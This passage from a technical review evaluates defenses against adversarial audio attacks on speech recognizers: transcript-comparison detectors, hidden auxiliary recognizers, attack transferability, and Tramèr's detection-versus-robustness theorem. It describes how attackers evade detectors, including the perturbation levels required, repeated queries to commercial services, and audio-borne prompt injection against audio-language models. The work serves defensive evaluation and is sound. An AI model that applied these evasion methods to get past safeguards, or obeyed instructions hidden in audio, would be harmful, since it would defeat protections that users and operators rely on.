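Detectors that rebuild the audio were much harder to evade. Defeating them completely took a perturbation with 27 to 30 times the amplitude of an ordinary attack, loud enough for people to hear clearly. But some of the high scores at lower volumes overstate the protection. At −29.4 decibels, only 34% of the examples against the mel detector and 43% of those against the LPC detector made DeepSpeech output the target, and failed attacks are probably easier to detect.

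In the loudest attack on the mel detector, only 31% of the altered copies produced the exact target transcript, but the AUROC was no better than chance. The alteration also changes the transcripts of benign speech, so the attacker only has to match the level of agreement seen in benign speech. A noisy or inaccurate auxiliary recognizer would similarly lower the agreement an attacker needs.

Hussain and colleagues also found that attacks on the undefended recognizer did not carry over to the defended one, even when they were loud. To fool such a detector, the attacker has to include the altered audio in the optimization.

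Attackers can sometimes evade a detector by weakening the attack. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) considers attackers who shrink the perturbation until a detector for voice identification misses it. This lowers their success rate, and a defense that adds noise may then disrupt the weakened attack. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case more favorable to the attacker. Its attack hides instructions in audio by steering an audio-language model's attention, and the detector checks for signs of this steering. Reducing the steering lowered the attack's success measure by at most 0.10, and the detector then missed 31% of the attacks.

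Abdullah and colleagues argue that a detector can be worthwhile if it forces attackers to use far more resources or add noise that people notice. By that standard, the mel and LPC versions of WaveGuard have some value, while Yang and colleagues' detector and the filter have almost none.

None of these studies tests a joint attack on MVP-EARS or on the network of Samizade and colleagues. For MVP-EARS, the main unknown is how much louder the adversarial perturbation would have to be. WaveGuard's two transcripts come from the same recognizer, and evading it required a perturbation 1 to 30 decibels louder, depending on the alteration. The increase needed to fool a second, independently built recognizer as well could fall inside or outside that range.

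Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of image classifiers trained to differ from one another, and cut its accuracy from 48% to zero. They also attacked three networks with different numerical precisions that decide by majority vote, and cut their accuracy to 1.5%. In both cases any wrong label counted as a success, and in the vote the attacker only had to fool a majority. Making several speech recognizers all output the same false sentence is harder, but training models to differ doesn't by itself stop an attack that targets them all.

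### Recognizers the attacker cannot inspect

A defender can try to deny attackers the gradients by keeping the auxiliary recognizers secret. Zeng and colleagues see commercial recognizers as having an advantage here because they reveal little that attackers can exploit. Attackers must then rely on adversarial examples transferring to the secret recognizers, and how well this works varies greatly with the attack.

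In *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023), Guo, Sun and colleagues hid the command "turn off the light" in 20 recordings by attacking a Kaldi recognizer, then tested the recordings on three Chinese commercial services. They compared an ordinary attack with one that kept dropout on and one that added strong random noise during the computation.

| Attack on Kaldi | Baidu | iFlytek | Alibaba |
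|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| With dropout | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| With strong random noise | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

With Kaldi as the protected recognizer and one of these services as the hidden auxiliary recognizer, comparing transcripts would catch at least 90% of the ordinary examples but fewer than half of those made with dropout. The strong noise worked about as well as dropout but drowned out the host audio.

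These figures overstate how well the attack would work against a recognizer whose transcripts never leave the defender's system. Guo and colleagues kept submitting each example to the services while computing it, and counted a success if the service output the command at any point. An attacker who can't see the transcripts can't do this. The defender should also be careful about revealing whether a recording was accepted, because an attacker can test examples against that verdict.

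Other attacks need no queries. According to *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, an earlier attack called TransAudio succeeded about 30% of the time and worked on recognizers whose architecture resembled the surrogate's. A hidden recognizer with a different architecture should help against TransAudio. It helps less against ZQ-Attack, which jointly attacks varied surrogates that stand in for the hidden recognizers.

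A rough calculation shows how much secrecy helps. Suppose ZQ-Attack's recordings fool each hidden recognizer 65% of the time, their average on open-source recognizers, and the failures are independent. A recording that fools the protected recognizer would then also fool one hidden recognizer 65% of the time and three of them 27% of the time. With five such recordings, the chance that at least one fools all three is about 80%. In practice, recognizers probably tend to fail on the same recordings, so adding more recognizers helps less than this calculation suggests. However, every rejected recording raises an alarm, so a service that locks an account after one or two alarms would prevent most of those attempts.

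### From a detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to reject attacked audio than to transcribe it correctly. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts and correctly labels an input *x*, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within a distance ε of *x*. Then one can construct a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every input within ε/2 of *x*.

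The construction takes an altered input *x̂* that lies within ε/2 of *x*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the new classifier outputs the label it gets. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of *x̂* for an input *x′* that the detector accepts, and outputs that label. The search always finds something, because *x* itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever it finds cannot be far from *x*:

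*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts *x′*, which is within ε of *x*, so the label of *x′* must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, so with unlimited computation, the option to reject doubles the perturbation distance a classifier can withstand. Doubling the amplitude of a sound is an increase of 6 decibels.

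Nobody could run this search on a real network, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check claims about detectors, not to build a classifier. Researchers have measured the robustness of image classifiers for years, and nobody knows how to improve it just by adding computation when the classifier runs. A detector that implies a far better classifier is therefore more likely to have been tested against weak attacks than to be a breakthrough. Of 14 published image detectors, 12 failed this check. One implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best known classifier reached 30%.

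The result partly carries over to speech. The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the perturbation's peak amplitude. A measure based on masking may not satisfy it, because how much noise a recording can hide depends on the recording. The theorem also counts any wrong label as a failure, whereas most audio detectors aim only at targeted attacks and may let a misspelling pass. But the same argument holds if any transcript reasonably close to what the speaker said counts as correct. A detector that reliably stopped every attack that replaces the sentence would then imply that a recognizer exists that resists such attacks at half the amplitude.

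Suppose that the error rates of MVP-EARS held for every possible perturbation up to −31 decibels, the average level in Carlini and Wagner's original attack on DeepSpeech. Its misses and false alarms add up to 0.25%, so Tramèr's construction would give a recognizer that prevents attackers from replacing the sentence in 99.75% of recordings, for perturbations up to −37 decibels. In the experiments of Hussain and colleagues, perturbations averaging −45 decibels made undefended DeepSpeech output the target sentence every time. More likely, the error rates of MVP-EARS hold only for the attacks that Zeng and colleagues tested. This conclusion is less certain for audio than for images, because the comparison depends on knowing how robust the best classifiers are, and Tramèr made it only for images.

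The theorem also concerns whether a successful attack exists, not whether anyone can find it. A detector with hidden recognizers may be vulnerable to many attacks and still stop an attacker who has no way to search for them. For such a detector, the relevant evidence is how often attacks transfer to its particular recognizers.
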